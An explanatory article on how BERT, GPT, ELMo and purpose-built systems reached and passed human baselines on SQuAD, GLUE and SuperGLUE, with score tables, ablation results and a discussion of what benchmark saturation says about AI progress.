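# How pretrained language models saturated GLUE, SuperGLUE and SQuAD, and what this shows about benchmarks and AI progress

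## The three benchmarks and the question they are used to answer

SQuAD, GLUE and SuperGLUE are collections of English-language test questions. Researchers published them between 2016 and 2019 to compare systems for natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text. Each is a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and has a public leaderboard where teams post their results. Each also has a human baseline, the score that a sample of people reached on the same kind of material, which researchers treated as the score to beat.

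Models soon passed the human scores on these benchmarks. *Challenges and Opportunities in NLP Benchmarking* puts the time from release to superhuman scores at about a year for GLUE and for SQuAD's second version, compared with more than 15 years for MNIST (reading handwritten digits) and Switchboard (transcribing telephone calls). *Dynabench* (2021), a paper proposing a new kind of test, also reports that GLUE saturated "within a year", but it may have taken nearly fifteen months. GLUE came out in April 2018, and *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019) gives the best GLUE score in early July 2019 as 88.4, against 87.1 for people. The SuperGLUE benchmark, GLUE's harder replacement, came out in May 2019, and models passed its human score about twenty months later.

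Most of the systems that did this were neural networks that had trained on large amounts of ordinary text before they saw any of the benchmark's questions. The exception is the first version of SQuAD, which systems built for that one test had largely beaten already. If scores rose because of the general method, a change that researchers make once and that raises scores on many tasks, then the benchmarks may only have recorded progress that was coming anyway, and publishing a new one may have little effect on the speed of AI progress. If scores rose because teams worked on the benchmarks themselves, then publishing one may speed progress up, at least on the ability it measures. People still discuss whether benchmarks speed up AI. In a February 2026 forum thread, *Is benchmarking AI capabilities positive EV?*, Michael Dickens called faster AI development "the biggest con by far" of making benchmarks.

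### SQuAD: finding the answer in a paragraph

The Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD) is a reading comprehension test. Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) paid crowdworkers, people who do small tasks online, to write 107,785 questions about paragraphs from 536 Wikipedia articles. The answer to every question is a span, an unbroken run of words in the paragraph. For example, one paragraph explains that precipitation falls under gravity, and the answer to "What causes precipitation to fall?" is "gravity". A program taking the test gets no list of options, so it has to choose among all the spans in the paragraph.

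SQuAD has two scores. Exact match (EM) is the share of answers identical to a reference answer, ignoring punctuation and the words "a", "an" and "the". F1 gives partial credit for overlapping words. Take a case that the SQuAD paper mentions, where one person marks "movement of the monsoon trough" and another marks only "monsoon trough". Treat the longer phrase as the reference and the shorter one as the program's answer:

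- Without "the", the reference has four words and the answer has two.
- Both words of the answer occur in the reference, so precision is 2/2 = 1.
- The answer covers two of the reference's four words, so recall is 2/4 = 0.5.
- F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 1 × 0.5 / 1.5, or about 0.67. EM is 0.

Each development and test question has at least three human answers. The program's answer is compared with each of them, and the highest score counts. If one annotator had marked "monsoon trough", the same answer would earn full marks on both measures.

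Rajpurkar and colleagues measured the human baseline by scoring one person's answer to each question against the other people's answers. Humans scored 77.0 EM and 86.8 F1 on version 1.0 of the dataset. Most of the mismatches, like the monsoon-trough one, were disagreements about where an answer starts and stops rather than misreadings of the paragraph. A program can learn the annotators' habits on that point from enough examples. For version 1.1, which became the standard version, the usual human figures are 82.3 EM and 91.2 F1.

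An obvious weakness of version 1.1 was that every question had an answer in the paragraph, so a program could pick the span that looked most related to the question without checking whether the text supported it. *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) added 53,775 questions, written by crowdworkers, that the paragraph does not answer, each with a tempting wrong answer nearby. For example, one paragraph mentions a 1937 treaty against hunting certain whales but never names it, so "What was the name of the 1937 treaty?" has no answer, though the same sentence contains "Bald Eagle Protection Act". SQuAD 2.0 combines these questions with the old ones. On an unanswerable question, abstaining scores 1 and anything else scores 0. Nearly half the test questions are unanswerable, so a program that always abstains gets 48.9 F1, which makes other scores on SQuAD 2.0 less impressive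 than they first appear.

### GLUE and SuperGLUE: many tasks, one number

GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation) has nine tasks, each of which takes a single sentence or a pair of sentences as input. Wang, Singh and colleagues assembled it from existing datasets (*GLUE*, 2018). The largest task is natural language inference (NLI), which means deciding whether one sentence follows from another. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) includes an example from this task in which the first sentence is "I am a lacto-vegetarian" and the second is "I enjoy eating cheese too much to abstain from dairy". The correct label is "neutral", meaning that the second sentence may or may not be true given the first. One of the four people who checked the item thought that the second sentence did follow.

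| Task | What the system decides | Training examples | Test examples | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | Is this sentence grammatical? | 8,500 | 1,000 | correlation |
| SST-2 | Is this line from a film review positive or negative? | 67,000 | 1,800 | accuracy |
| MRPC | Do two news sentences mean the same? | 3,700 | 1,700 | accuracy and F1 |
| STS-B | How similar are two sentences, from 1 to 5? | 7,000 | 1,400 | two correlations |
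| QQP | Do two questions from the site Quora ask the same thing? | 364,000 | 391,000 | accuracy and F1 |
| MNLI | Does sentence one entail sentence two, contradict it, or neither? | 393,000 | 20,000 | accuracy |
| QNLI | Does this Wikipedia sentence contain the answer to the question? | 105,000 | 5,400 | accuracy |
| RTE | Does sentence two follow from sentence one? | 2,500 | 3,000 | accuracy |
| WNLI | Does the sentence entail a copy with the pronoun filled in? | 634 | 146 | accuracy |

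The GLUE score is the unweighted average of nine task scores. Where a task has two measures, the website averages those first. One more correct answer on WNLI, which has 146 test items, adds about 0.08 points to the GLUE score, as much as about 137 more correct answers on MNLI. A team seeking a higher rank therefore has good reason to spend its time on the smallest tasks.

GLUE keeps its test labels hidden, although only four of the nine test sets (CoLA, QQP, MNLI and WNLI) used labels that had never been public in any form. A team downloads the test sentences, runs its system on them and uploads the predictions to the GLUE website, which scores them. The site allows two submissions a day, a limit meant to stop teams from tuning their systems to the test by trial and error.

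SuperGLUE works the same way, with eight tasks chosen because they were hard for the systems of 2019 but easy for most educated people. Some tasks have whole paragraphs as input, such as BoolQ, which has yes/no questions about a short passage. Others have only a few short sentences. In one item from COPA, a test of cause and effect, the system is given "My body cast a shadow over the grass" and must choose whether the cause was that the sun was rising or that the grass was cut. Training sets range from 250 to 101,000 examples, and COPA has 400. Each task again counts equally, and the site adds a limit of six submissions a month.

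### Pretraining, then fine-tuning

The method that conquered these tests has a few steps:

1. A team trains a large neural network to guess missing or upcoming words in a large body of text, such as books and Wikipedia. Nobody has to label anything, because the text itself contains the right answers. This is pretraining.
2. The team copies the network and attaches a small output layer for one task.
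3. The copy trains on that task's labelled examples, usually for a few passes, and all of its internal numbers (its parameters) shift a little. This is fine-tuning.
4. For the next task, the team goes back to the same pretrained network and makes a new copy.

The output layer is small. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) describes a Google model with 340 million parameters, and fine-tuning it for a three-way choice such as MNLI adds only 3 × 1,024 new ones. Fine-tuning also takes little computation. Anyone who starts from the pretrained model can reproduce any result in the paper within an hour on a single Cloud TPU, Google's rentable AI processor. Pretraining takes much more computation, but a team does it only once.

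Each of these benchmarks came with labelled training data, including 87,599 questions in SQuAD 1.1 and 130,319 in SQuAD 2.0. The pretrained models reported to beat people on GLUE in these years had first been trained on GLUE's own examples, thousands of them for most tasks. In few-shot prompting, which is much closer to how people use language models now, a model instead sees a handful of examples in its input and gets no further training.

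### What counts as saturation

Researchers call a benchmark "saturated" when the top systems match or beat the human baseline, or when their scores are so close together that the benchmark no longer separates them. Both uses make sense, since each condition takes away something people wanted from the test, but one can occur without the other.

In *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023) count humans as having fallen to 8th place on the SuperGLUE leaderboard, 23rd on GLUE and 30th on SQuAD 2.0. They also show that the human baseline is imprecise. For six of the ten SuperGLUE tasks they list (the eight main tasks plus two diagnostic sets), the human score is based on a random sample of 100 test items. For BoolQ, that is 3% of the test items given to models.

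Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, define saturation without a human baseline. They call a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and near the highest observed. They divide the gap between the best and fifth-best models' scores by its standard error to get a ratio *R*, then compute an index exp(−*R*²). The index is near 1 when the gap is small relative to its standard error and near 0 when it is large. Of 60 language benchmarks, 29 scored 0.7 or more, which they class as high saturation.

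Whether BoolQ counts as saturated depends on the criterion and on the sample size used. The five leading SuperGLUE systems that Declerck and colleagues list scored between 90.5 and 92.4 on it, all above the human score of 89.0, so it was saturated by the human criterion. To calculate the standard error in their index, Akhtar and colleagues use the square root of the number of test items as the sample size, so that very large test sets don't dominate the comparison. For BoolQ's 3,245 items, this gives an index of about 0.88, which is high saturation. With the full 3,245 as the sample size, the index drops to under 0.001. The 1.9-point gap between the leading systems is then nearly three standard errors wide, so the test still separates the models. In their sensitivity check, switching between the two settings barely changed the ranking of benchmarks, but only 18% of them stayed in the same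 saturation class.

So the statistical criterion is good for ranking benchmarks but less reliable for deciding whether a particular one is saturated. The human score is a weak criterion too, but it is more useful for dating what happened between 2018 and 2021, because we can check whether a system had passed it by a given day. Other benchmarks also saturated quickly. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022) reports that a sizable portion of new language benchmarks did so, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) reports that most AI benchmarks now saturate within years or even months.

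### Three things "the benchmark drove the gain" can mean

People who say a benchmark drove progress may mean quite different things, and the differences matter for judging whether publishing a benchmark speeds up AI.

They may mean benchmark-specific work, the changes a team makes to raise its score on one benchmark or task, such as a special input format or extra training data. The gains from this work vary a lot. Before fine-tuning BERT on SQuAD 1.1, Devlin and colleagues trained it on TriviaQA, another question-answering dataset, and skipping that step lowered their score by only 0.1 to 0.4 F1 points. For RTE, the smaller of GLUE's two main inference tasks and one that SuperGLUE kept, Wang and colleagues first trained BERT on the much larger MNLI dataset, which raised accuracy from 71.6 to 79.0. If most of the improvement to human-level scores came from work like this, then benchmarks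 make scores rise faster, but it is doubtful that they speed up much else.

They may mean fine-tuning on the benchmark's training set, which contains examples of the same kind as the test questions. Williams and colleagues showed how much this can matter by testing one network design, ESIM, on SNLI, an older inference dataset. ESIM got 86.7% right when trained on SNLI's own examples, but only 60.7% when trained on MNLI, which uses the same three labels and was collected in nearly the same way. Always guessing the most common label gets 34.3%. ESIM predates BERT, and a pretrained network might lose less from the change in training data. Still, the 26-point difference is larger than the room for improvement left on most leaderboards.

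The benchmarks also differ in this kind of influence. The SQuAD team created new questions, so that training data would not have existed without SQuAD. GLUE and SuperGLUE repackaged datasets that were mostly public already, so a lab could have fine-tuned on them without either benchmark.

Or they may mean field-level steering, the influence of benchmarks on which general methods researchers choose to develop. GLUE's makers wanted to have this influence. They included tasks with very little training data, such as WNLI with 634 examples, to "favor and encourage" models that share knowledge across tasks, and they expected that training a separate model from scratch for each task would stop being competitive. The SuperGLUE team preferred tasks with simple formats, so that nobody would have a reason to build a complex model for just one of them, and described GLUE as a "testbed and showcase" for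 BERT and its predecessor GPT. That description comes from people who had built the benchmark, and "showcase" suggests that GLUE displayed methods that already existed. It is harder to tell whether GLUE changed what anyone chose to invent, since that depends on what researchers would have built without it.

Because benchmarks can steer research, the method and the benchmark can also both deserve credit. Even if pretraining is a general method and the winning scores took almost no benchmark-specific work, benchmarks could still have sped up its development by giving researchers a reason to pursue it.

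## One pretrained model, eleven tasks: BERT in October 2018

BERT is the best single case for judging how far a general method could raise scores with little benchmark-specific work. In October 2018 Devlin and colleagues took one pretrained network, fine-tuned a separate copy for each of eleven tasks, and reported new records on all of them. In the paper's May 2019 revision, the eleven are eight of the nine GLUE tasks, both versions of SQuAD, and SWAG, a multiple-choice test about what happens next in a video. They also tried a twelfth task, named-entity recognition (marking the names of people, places and organisations in news text), but did not set a record on it.

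### How BERT trains on plain text

BERT is a transformer, a neural network that builds a representation of each word, layer by layer, using the other words in the input. It works with tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words from a vocabulary of 30,000.

Four months earlier, in June 2018, Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues, in *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, had introduced GPT, a transformer that learns to predict each word from the words before it. GPT can't use the words that come after. If every word could draw on both neighbours through many layers, the word to be guessed would leak into its own prediction. Devlin's team got around this by hiding words:

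1. Pick 15% of the tokens at random.
2. Replace 80% of the picked tokens with a blank marker and 10% with a random token, and leave the last 10% alone.
3. Train the network to guess the original token at every picked position, using the text on both sides.

If "hairy" is picked in the sentence "my dog is hairy", the network gets "my dog is" and a blank 80% of the time, "my dog is" and a random word such as "apple" 10% of the time, and the original sentence 10% of the time. The random and unchanged words are included because the blank marker never appears in real tasks, so a network trained only to fill in blanks might do worse on them. This precaution hardly mattered for fine-tuned models. Accuracy on MNLI, the largest GLUE task, was 84.3% with a blank every time and 84.2% with the 80/10/10 rule. The network was also trained to decide whether one passage follows another.

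The team trained BERT on 3.3 billion words, 800 million from books and 2.5 billion from English Wikipedia, and went through the text about 40 times. The smaller version, BERT-base, has 12 layers and 110 million parameters, and BERT-large has 24 layers and 340 million. Each took four days to train, BERT-base on 16 of Google's TPU chips and BERT-large on 64.

BERT's pretraining used no labels from any benchmark. Some of the text overlapped, because the pretraining data included Wikipedia, the source of SQuAD's paragraphs and of the sentences in QNLI, the GLUE task made from SQuAD.

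### What the team added for each task

For a classification task, the team puts a special marker at the start of the input and uses the network's final vector for that marker, *C*, as a summary of the whole input. In BERT-large, *C* is a list of 1,024 numbers. The new output layer is a table of weights *W* with one row per label, and the label probabilities are

softmax(*CW*^T)

Multiplying *C* by the weights gives one score per label, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 for MNLI's three labels would become 67%, 24% and 9%. When a task has two sentences, the team joins them into one input, divided by a separator, so the same formula works for inference, paraphrase and grammar judgements.

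SQuAD needs a different output, because the answer is a span of the paragraph. Here the team adds two vectors, *S* for the start of an answer and *E* for the end. If *T*_i is the network's final vector for token *i*, the score of the span from token *i* to token *j* is

*S*·*T*_i + *E*·*T*_j

and the system answers with the highest-scoring span that doesn't end before it starts. That makes 2,048 new numbers in a network of 340 million, where earlier SQuAD systems had whole layers designed for matching questions to paragraphs. For SQuAD 2.0, the marker at the start of the input stands for "no answer" and gets the score *S*·*C* + *E*·*C*. The system gives a span only if its score beats that one by more than a threshold, which the team set using the development data. SWAG takes a single new vector.

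The BERT team still did some benchmark-specific work. Fine-tuning was quick, so they tried several learning rates for each task and kept the best, whereas GPT had used one rate throughout. On WNLI, GLUE's smallest task, they submitted the more common label for every item, because every trained system so far, including GPT, had scored below the 65.1% this gives. A small part of BERT's lead over GPT on GLUE therefore comes from this constant answer.

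### Where the gains were large and where they were small

The table compares BERT's test scores with the best earlier results listed in the revised paper. Nangia and Bowman (2019) measured the GLUE human score in *Human vs. Muppet*, seven months after BERT appeared. "Error removed" is the gain divided by 100 minus the earlier score. It is only a rough guide for GLUE because the GLUE average mixes different measures.

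| Test | Best earlier system | BERT | Gain | Error removed | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLUE, average | 72.8 (GPT) | 80.5 | +7.7 | 28% | 87.1 |
| SQuAD 1.1, F1 | 91.7 | 93.2 | +1.5 | 18% | 91.2 |
| SQuAD 2.0, F1 | 78.0 | 83.1 | +5.1 | 23% | 89.5 |
| SWAG, accuracy | 78.0 (GPT) | 86.3 | +8.3 | 38% | 85.0 (one expert), 88.0 (five workers) |
| Named entities, F1 | 93.1 | 92.8 | −0.3 | none | not given |

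BERT's gain on SWAG, in points, was more than five times its gain on SQuAD 1.1. Much of that difference comes from how much room each test had left. Before BERT, the top SQuAD 1.1 system was already above the human score and 8.3 points short of a perfect one, while the top SWAG system was 22 points short. As a share of the remaining error, the gain on SWAG was about twice the gain on SQuAD 1.1.

The SQuAD 1.1 figure also makes BERT look a little better than it was, because it comes from an ensemble of seven models with extra training on TriviaQA. A single BERT-large with the same extra training scored 91.8, 0.1 points above the best earlier ensemble.

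Named-entity recognition doesn't fit the pattern so well, since there were still 6.9 points to gain and BERT gained none of them. One likely reason is that name taggers had already benefited from pretraining. In *Deep contextualized word representations*, Peters, Neumann and colleagues (2018) had used a pretrained model called ELMo to raise a tagger's score from 90.15 to 92.22. BERT's tagger also lacked the final layer that ELMo's tagger used to score the whole sequence of tags together. BERT still came within 0.3 points of the record with this simpler tagger, which is decent evidence of its generality.

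GLUE's average hides the same kind of unevenness. The next table breaks the average down by task. It starts with the best pre-GPT system, which was trained on all the tasks at once and took ELMo's representations as input.

| Task and measure | ELMo-based model | GPT | BERT-large | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA, correlation | 18.9 | 45.4 | 60.5 | 66.4 |
| SST-2, accuracy | 91.6 | 91.3 | 94.9 | 97.8 |
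| MRPC, F1 | 83.5 | 82.3 | 89.3 | 86.3 |
| STS-B, correlation | 72.8 | 82.0 | 87.6 | 92.7 |
| QQP, F1 | 63.3 | 70.3 | 72.1 | 59.5 |
| MNLI, accuracy | 72.2 | 82.1 | 86.7 | 92.0 |
| QNLI, accuracy | 82.1 | 88.1 | 92.7 | 91.2 |
| RTE, accuracy | 61.7 | 56.0 | 70.1 | 93.6 |

GPT was furthest below people on RTE (37.6 points) and CoLA (21.0), and BERT improved on GPT most on those same two tasks, by 14.1 and 15.1 points. Those two improvements account for 3.2 of the 7.7 points BERT gained over GPT on the GLUE average. On QQP, where GPT already scored higher than people, BERT gained only 1.8 points. MRPC is the main exception to this pattern, because BERT gained 7.0 points there even though GPT was only 4.0 below people.

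BERT's leads over the human scores on QQP and QNLI are hard to interpret. Nangia and Bowman's annotators had brief instructions and 20 practice examples, while BERT had 364,000 training examples for QQP. Nangia and Bowman found it hard to write instructions that matched QQP's labels, so BERT may lead there mostly because it saw enough examples to learn the labelling habits. BERT's 1.5-point lead on QNLI is about as large as the change in its score when GLUE's organisers revised that test set.

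A shortage of labelled data also explains part of BERT's shortfall on some tasks. MNLI and RTE are both inference tasks, and people do about equally well on them. BERT-large scored 86.7 on MNLI, which has 393,000 training examples, and 70.1 on RTE, which has 2,500. Nangia and Bowman tested this directly by fine-tuning BERT-large on at most 5,000, 1,000 or 500 examples per task, and its GLUE average fell to 75.8, 70.7 and 68.5 respectively.

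With 500 examples per task, BERT nearly matched the 68.9 that the best system before GPT had reached with the full training sets, so pretraining had replaced a lot of labelled data. But BERT still needed the benchmark's own examples for the last 12 points. It was well short of the goal that Bowman, who helped build GLUE, described in a talk called *Task-Independent Language Understanding*, which was a network that could solve a new task with "only enough training data to define the possible outputs".

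### SWAG, the largest gain

SWAG was about two months old when BERT passed its human expert score. *SWAG* (Zellers, Bisk and colleagues, 2018) has 113,000 questions built from video captions, each with the start of a scene and four possible endings. For example, after "On stage, a woman takes a seat at the piano", the right ending is that she "nervously sets her fingers on the keys", and one of the wrong ones is that she "sits on a bench as her sister plays with the doll".

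The right ending is usually the real next caption, and a language model wrote the wrong ones. To stop systems from spotting the machine-written endings by their style, the team used what they call adversarial filtering. They generated 1,023 wrong endings per scene and trained simple classifiers to tell real endings from generated ones. They then replaced the endings that the classifiers caught, and repeated the process until the classifiers did little better than guessing. Even so, they warned that "subtle artifacts still likely remain". The best model they tested on the finished dataset, a purpose-built inference network with ELMo's representations, got 59.2%.

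BERT-large scored 86.3% on SWAG, 1.3 points above a human expert and 1.7 below the majority vote of five crowdworkers. The expert was the SWAG paper's first author, who answered 100 questions and got 85 right. A score from so few questions has a standard error of about 3.6 points, so both differences mean very little.

The warning about artifacts turned out to be right. In 2019 Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019), in *HellaSwag*, took away parts of the questions and retrained BERT-large on what was left:

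- With the full question, it got 86.7% on the validation set.
- With the scene removed and only the four endings left, it got 74.8%.
- With the scene kept but the words of each ending shuffled, it lost less than 10 points.
- With the scene removed and the endings shuffled as well, it still got 60.4%, where guessing gives 25%.

Four scrambled endings without the scene are not enough to work out what happens next, so BERT must have been picking up differences in word choice between people and the language model that wrote the wrong answers. The filtering had removed the differences that its own, simpler classifiers could detect. When the researchers ran the filter again with BERT as the classifier, BERT's accuracy never fell below about 75% on endings from SWAG's generator, but it dropped below 30% on endings written by GPT.

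BERT learned most of this during fine-tuning. With 64 training examples it already beat the ELMo-based model's 59%, but it needed more than 16,000 to get close to human accuracy. After training on SWAG, it scored only 34.6% on HellaSwag, a new test of the same kind with better-written wrong answers.

SWAG shows how a general method can produce a quite specific gain. The ELMo-based model had the same training questions and the same artifacts to exploit, and it scored 59%, so BERT's pretraining and full fine-tuning clearly made a difference. But much of that difference came from getting better at detecting one generator's style, so the 27-point gain over the ELMo-based model is poor evidence of a 27-point improvement in common sense.

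### What size and direction contributed

Devlin and colleagues also retrained BERT, changing one feature at a time to see which mattered. These runs are better evidence of generality than BERT's record scores, because the competing systems differ from BERT in many ways at once.

The first ingredient is size. The researchers compared six networks, from 3 layers up to 24, and measured each one's perplexity, a measure of error at guessing hidden words in text it had not trained on. A perplexity of 4 means that the network is as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among four tokens. From the smallest network to the largest:

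- perplexity fell from 5.84 to 3.23
- MNLI accuracy rose from 77.9 to 86.6
- MRPC accuracy rose from 79.8 to 87.8
- SST-2 accuracy rose from 88.4 to 93.7

Scores on all three tasks improved at every step. A bigger pretrained network helped nearly as much on MRPC as on MNLI, which has a hundred times more data. This is surprising because a network with hundreds of millions of parameters might be expected to simply memorise MRPC's roughly 3,600 training examples. Enlarging the pretrained network is about the closest the paper comes to a purely general method.

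Lower perplexity eventually stops bringing higher task scores. In *UltraBERT*, Park, Lee and Kang (2026) trained BERT-like networks on up to 8.8 trillion tokens. Scores on GLUE and SQuAD 2.0 levelled off after 1 to 2 trillion, while the error on held-out text kept falling. BERT trained on roughly 128 billion tokens, including repeats, so it stopped long before that point. Park, Lee and Kang also found that, with enough training, hiding fewer words gives better scores on both benchmarks, so BERT's 15% was workable but not optimal.

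The second ingredient is the use of context on both sides of a word. The team trained a version of BERT-base that, like GPT, could only use the words to the left. It scored 10.1 F1 points lower on SQuAD 1.1 than an otherwise matching network that used both sides (77.8 against 87.9), and 9.0 points lower on MRPC (77.5 against 86.5). The gap was 1.8 points on MNLI and about half a point each on QNLI and SST-2.

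The SQuAD loss is partly due to the set-up. The left-only restriction stayed in place during fine-tuning, so the network had to predict whether a word begins the answer without using the words after it. Adding a small two-way network on top raised the SQuAD score to 84.9, leaving a gap of 3.0, but slightly lowered the MRPC score.

A larger experiment supports the main result, with exceptions. Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2025), in *Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?*, trained 38 models on the same data, some by hiding words and some left to right, and let all of them use context from both directions during fine-tuning. Hiding words generally worked better, with the largest difference in question answering. Left-to-right training did as well or better on tasks that label individual words, such as named-entity recognition, and models trained this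 way learned faster at the start. BERT's advantage over GPT therefore depended somewhat on which tests people used, and SQuAD was the kind that favoured it most.

BERT-base allows a closer comparison with GPT, because Devlin's team deliberately made it the same size. The two still differ in other respects. GPT trained on the 800 million words of books only, about a quarter of BERT's text, and in batches a quarter as large. On MNLI the published scores line up in an informative way, although GPT's is from the test set and the others are from the development set:

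| Model | MNLI accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT | 82.1 |
| BERT-base, left to right | 82.1 |
| BERT-base, both directions | 83.9 |
| BERT-base, both directions, plus the second exercise | 84.4 |
| BERT-large | 86.6 |

The left-to-right BERT was trained on four times as much text as GPT and scored the same, so the extra text seems to have helped little by itself on this task. About half of the 4.5-point gain came from the new training exercises and half from the larger network, neither of which was specific to MNLI.

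### ELMo and GPT had shown the same pattern

BERT was the third pretrained model in 2018 to set records on a whole collection of tasks. ELMo came first, early in the year. It consists of two language models, one running forwards and one backwards, trained on about 30 million sentences. Peters and colleagues then froze it and fed its representations of each word into models that other researchers had already designed for particular tasks. Scores rose on all six tasks they tried:

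- question answering (SQuAD 1.1), from 81.1 to 85.8
- inference (SNLI), from 88.0 to 88.7
- working out who did what to whom, from 81.4 to 84.6
- linking phrases that refer to the same thing, from 67.2 to 70.4
- named entities, from 90.15 to 92.22
- five-way sentiment, from 51.4 to 54.7

These gains are over the team's own starting models. The improvement over the best earlier single systems was 1.4 points on SQuAD and 0.1 on SNLI. ELMo could be added to many task-specific systems, but somebody still had to build a good system for each task.

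GPT removed most of that work. Radford and colleagues fine-tuned the whole network for each task, as BERT's team later did, and wrote every input as a single sequence of text. They set records on 9 of 12 datasets. The gains were again uneven, ranging from 0.6 points on SNLI to 10.4 on CoLA, with a gain of 8.9 on a test of choosing the right ending to a short story. GPT scored below the best earlier results on RTE, SST-2 and MRPC.

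They also ran the most direct test of pretraining in any of the three papers. When they trained the same transformer on the same labelled examples without pretraining, its average over eight GLUE tasks fell from 74.7 to 59.9. Scores fell on every task. The sentence-similarity task STS-B dropped from 82.0 to 30.9, while RTE, where GPT was already weak, dropped only from 56.0 to 53.8. An LSTM, an older kind of network, averaged 69.1 with pretraining, 9 points higher than the transformer without it.

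## SQuAD: the first version fell to purpose-built systems, the second to pretrained ones

BERT set records on both versions of SQuAD. Other systems had passed the human EM score on SQuAD 1.1 nine months earlier, but on SQuAD 2.0 the best system without BERT was still 11.5 F1 points below the human score. SQuAD 2.0 differs mainly in having unanswerable questions, so comparing the two versions shows how systems that did well on the first coped with a small change to the test.

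### The climb on SQuAD 1.1

Rajpurkar and colleagues supplied the first serious entry themselves in June 2016. It was a logistic regression, a simple statistical model that scores each candidate phrase by adding up weighted features, such as how many words the phrase's sentence shares with the question. It had 180 million features and scored 40.4 EM and 51.0 F1. It picked the right sentence 79.3% of the time, so most of its mistakes came from choosing the wrong words within the right sentence.

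Neural networks overtook it within months. According to Valley News, the first outside entry came in August 2016 from a team at Singapore Management University. By the following April, more than 17 teams were competing, according to *CS224n Competition on The Stanford Question Answering Dataset with CodaLab* (Rajpurkar, Koo and Liang, 2017). The table shows some of the systems that led or nearly led.

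| By | System | EM | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2016 | Logistic regression | 40.4 | 51.0 |
| Late 2016 | Match-LSTM (Singapore) | 64.7 | 73.7 |
| Late 2016 | BiDAF | 68.0 | 77.3 |
| October 2017 | R-NET (Microsoft) | 76.5 | 84.3 |
| January 2018 | SLQA+, ensemble (Alibaba) | 82.4 | 88.6 |
| April 2018 | QANet, ensemble (Google and Carnegie Mellon) | 83.9 | 89.7 |
| December 2018 | QANet, ensemble | 84.5 | 90.5 |
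| December 2018 | nlnet, ensemble | 86.0 | 91.7 |
| | People | 82.3 | 91.2 |

More than half of the rise in F1 came in the first few months. After that, teams gained a few points at a time. They passed the human EM score in January 2018, but SLQA+ was still 2.6 points below the human F1 score. QANet never reached that F1 score in these results, and nlnet was the only system that did.

### How a purpose-built system worked

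Most of these systems had the same five parts. Yu, Dohan and colleagues (2018), in *QANet*, describe theirs in this order:

1. The system turns each word into a list of 500 numbers. Of these, 300 come from GloVe, a ready-made table of word vectors, and 200 come from the word's spelling.
2. An encoder adjusts each word's numbers in light of the words around it, in the question and the paragraph separately.
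3. An attention layer compares every word of the paragraph with every word of the question.
4. More encoder layers process the paragraph, which now carries information about the question.
5. The output layer gives every position in the paragraph a probability of being the start of the answer and a probability of being the end. The system picks the span with the highest product of the two.

The third part matched words in the paragraph with words in the question. For the question "What causes precipitation to fall?", the network might give the paragraph's word "falls" similarity scores of 0, 1, 1, 0 and 3 with the five question words. Softmax turns these scores into weights of about 73% on "fall", 10% each on "causes" and "precipitation", and 4% each on "What" and "to". The network then uses the weights to average the question words' vectors, and attaches the result to "falls". Later layers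 can learn that the answer is often next to a word with such a close match, as it is here, where the next words are "under gravity".

Much of the competition was over this layer. BiDAF, the system in *Bidirectional Attention Flow for Machine Comprehension* (2016), runs the comparison from paragraph to question and back. Alibaba's team added another round of attention, from the paragraph to itself. BERT kept the fifth part almost unchanged and replaced the other four with its pretrained network.

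Yu and colleagues also made extra training data by machine-translating the sentences of SQuAD's paragraphs into French or German and back into English, which produced paraphrases. They kept the questions unchanged and replaced each answer with the most similar words in the paraphrase. For example, "Department of Pre-Professional Studies" became "Department of Preparatory Studies". Training on about three times as much data raised development scores by 1.5 EM and 1.1 F1.

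The other parts of QANet contributed similar amounts. Removing the convolutions (layers that combine neighbouring words) from the encoders lowered F1 by 2.7 points, and removing self-attention lowered it by 1.3. Benchmark-specific work on SQuAD 1.1 consisted of many such changes, each adding one to three points, often followed by an ensemble.

The designs also worked on other reading tests. BiDAF set a record on a fill-in-the-blank test about news stories with only its output layer changed. QANet scored 56.6 F1 on the Wikipedia part of TriviaQA, where the best earlier system of its type had scored 52.9. But both needed retraining on the new dataset, and both needed a question and a passage to compare. They therefore could not be used to judge whether a sentence is grammatical, a task BERT's team handled by swapping the output layer.

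### Some of these systems already used pretraining

Pretraining played some part in the fall of SQuAD 1.1. Even QANet used GloVe vectors, which are learned from unlabelled text. Their contribution was limited because GloVe gives a word the same vector in every sentence, so QANet had to learn from SQuAD how words combine.

ELMo was a bigger step, because its vector for a word depends on the sentence around it. DocQA, another system built for questions about documents, scored 81.0 F1 on SQuAD 1.1 without ELMo and 85.8 with it. That 4.8-point gain is larger than the effect of any single part that Yu and colleagues tested in QANet. Peters and colleagues also found that it hardly mattered where they added ELMo. Their system scored 85.1 on the development set with ELMo at the input, 84.8 with it near the output and 85.6 with both, compared with 80.8 without it.

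Alibaba's SLQA+, described in *Multi-Granularity Hierarchical Attention Fusion Networks for Reading Comprehension and Question Answering* (Wang, Yan and Wu, 2018), used both GloVe and ELMo. A single model scored 79.2 EM and 86.6 F1, only 0.6 and 0.8 points above DocQA with ELMo. Combining several models in an ensemble added 3.2 EM points, and SLQA+ would have stayed below the human score without that gain. Its new attention layers may have helped, but ELMo and the ensemble probably contributed more.

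Nobody outside the teams that built the strongest systems can say how much pretraining contributed to them. QANet's single-model EM rose from 76.2 in October 2017 to 82.2 in April 2018, but Devlin and colleagues note that neither the improved QANet nor nlnet had an up-to-date public description. The published version of QANet, which used GloVe as its only pretrained word representation, was more than six points below the human score on both EM and F1. Benchmark-specific work clearly took systems most of the way to the human score, but it is uncertain whether it could have reached that score without something like ELMo.

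### "Computer AI can now read better than you do"

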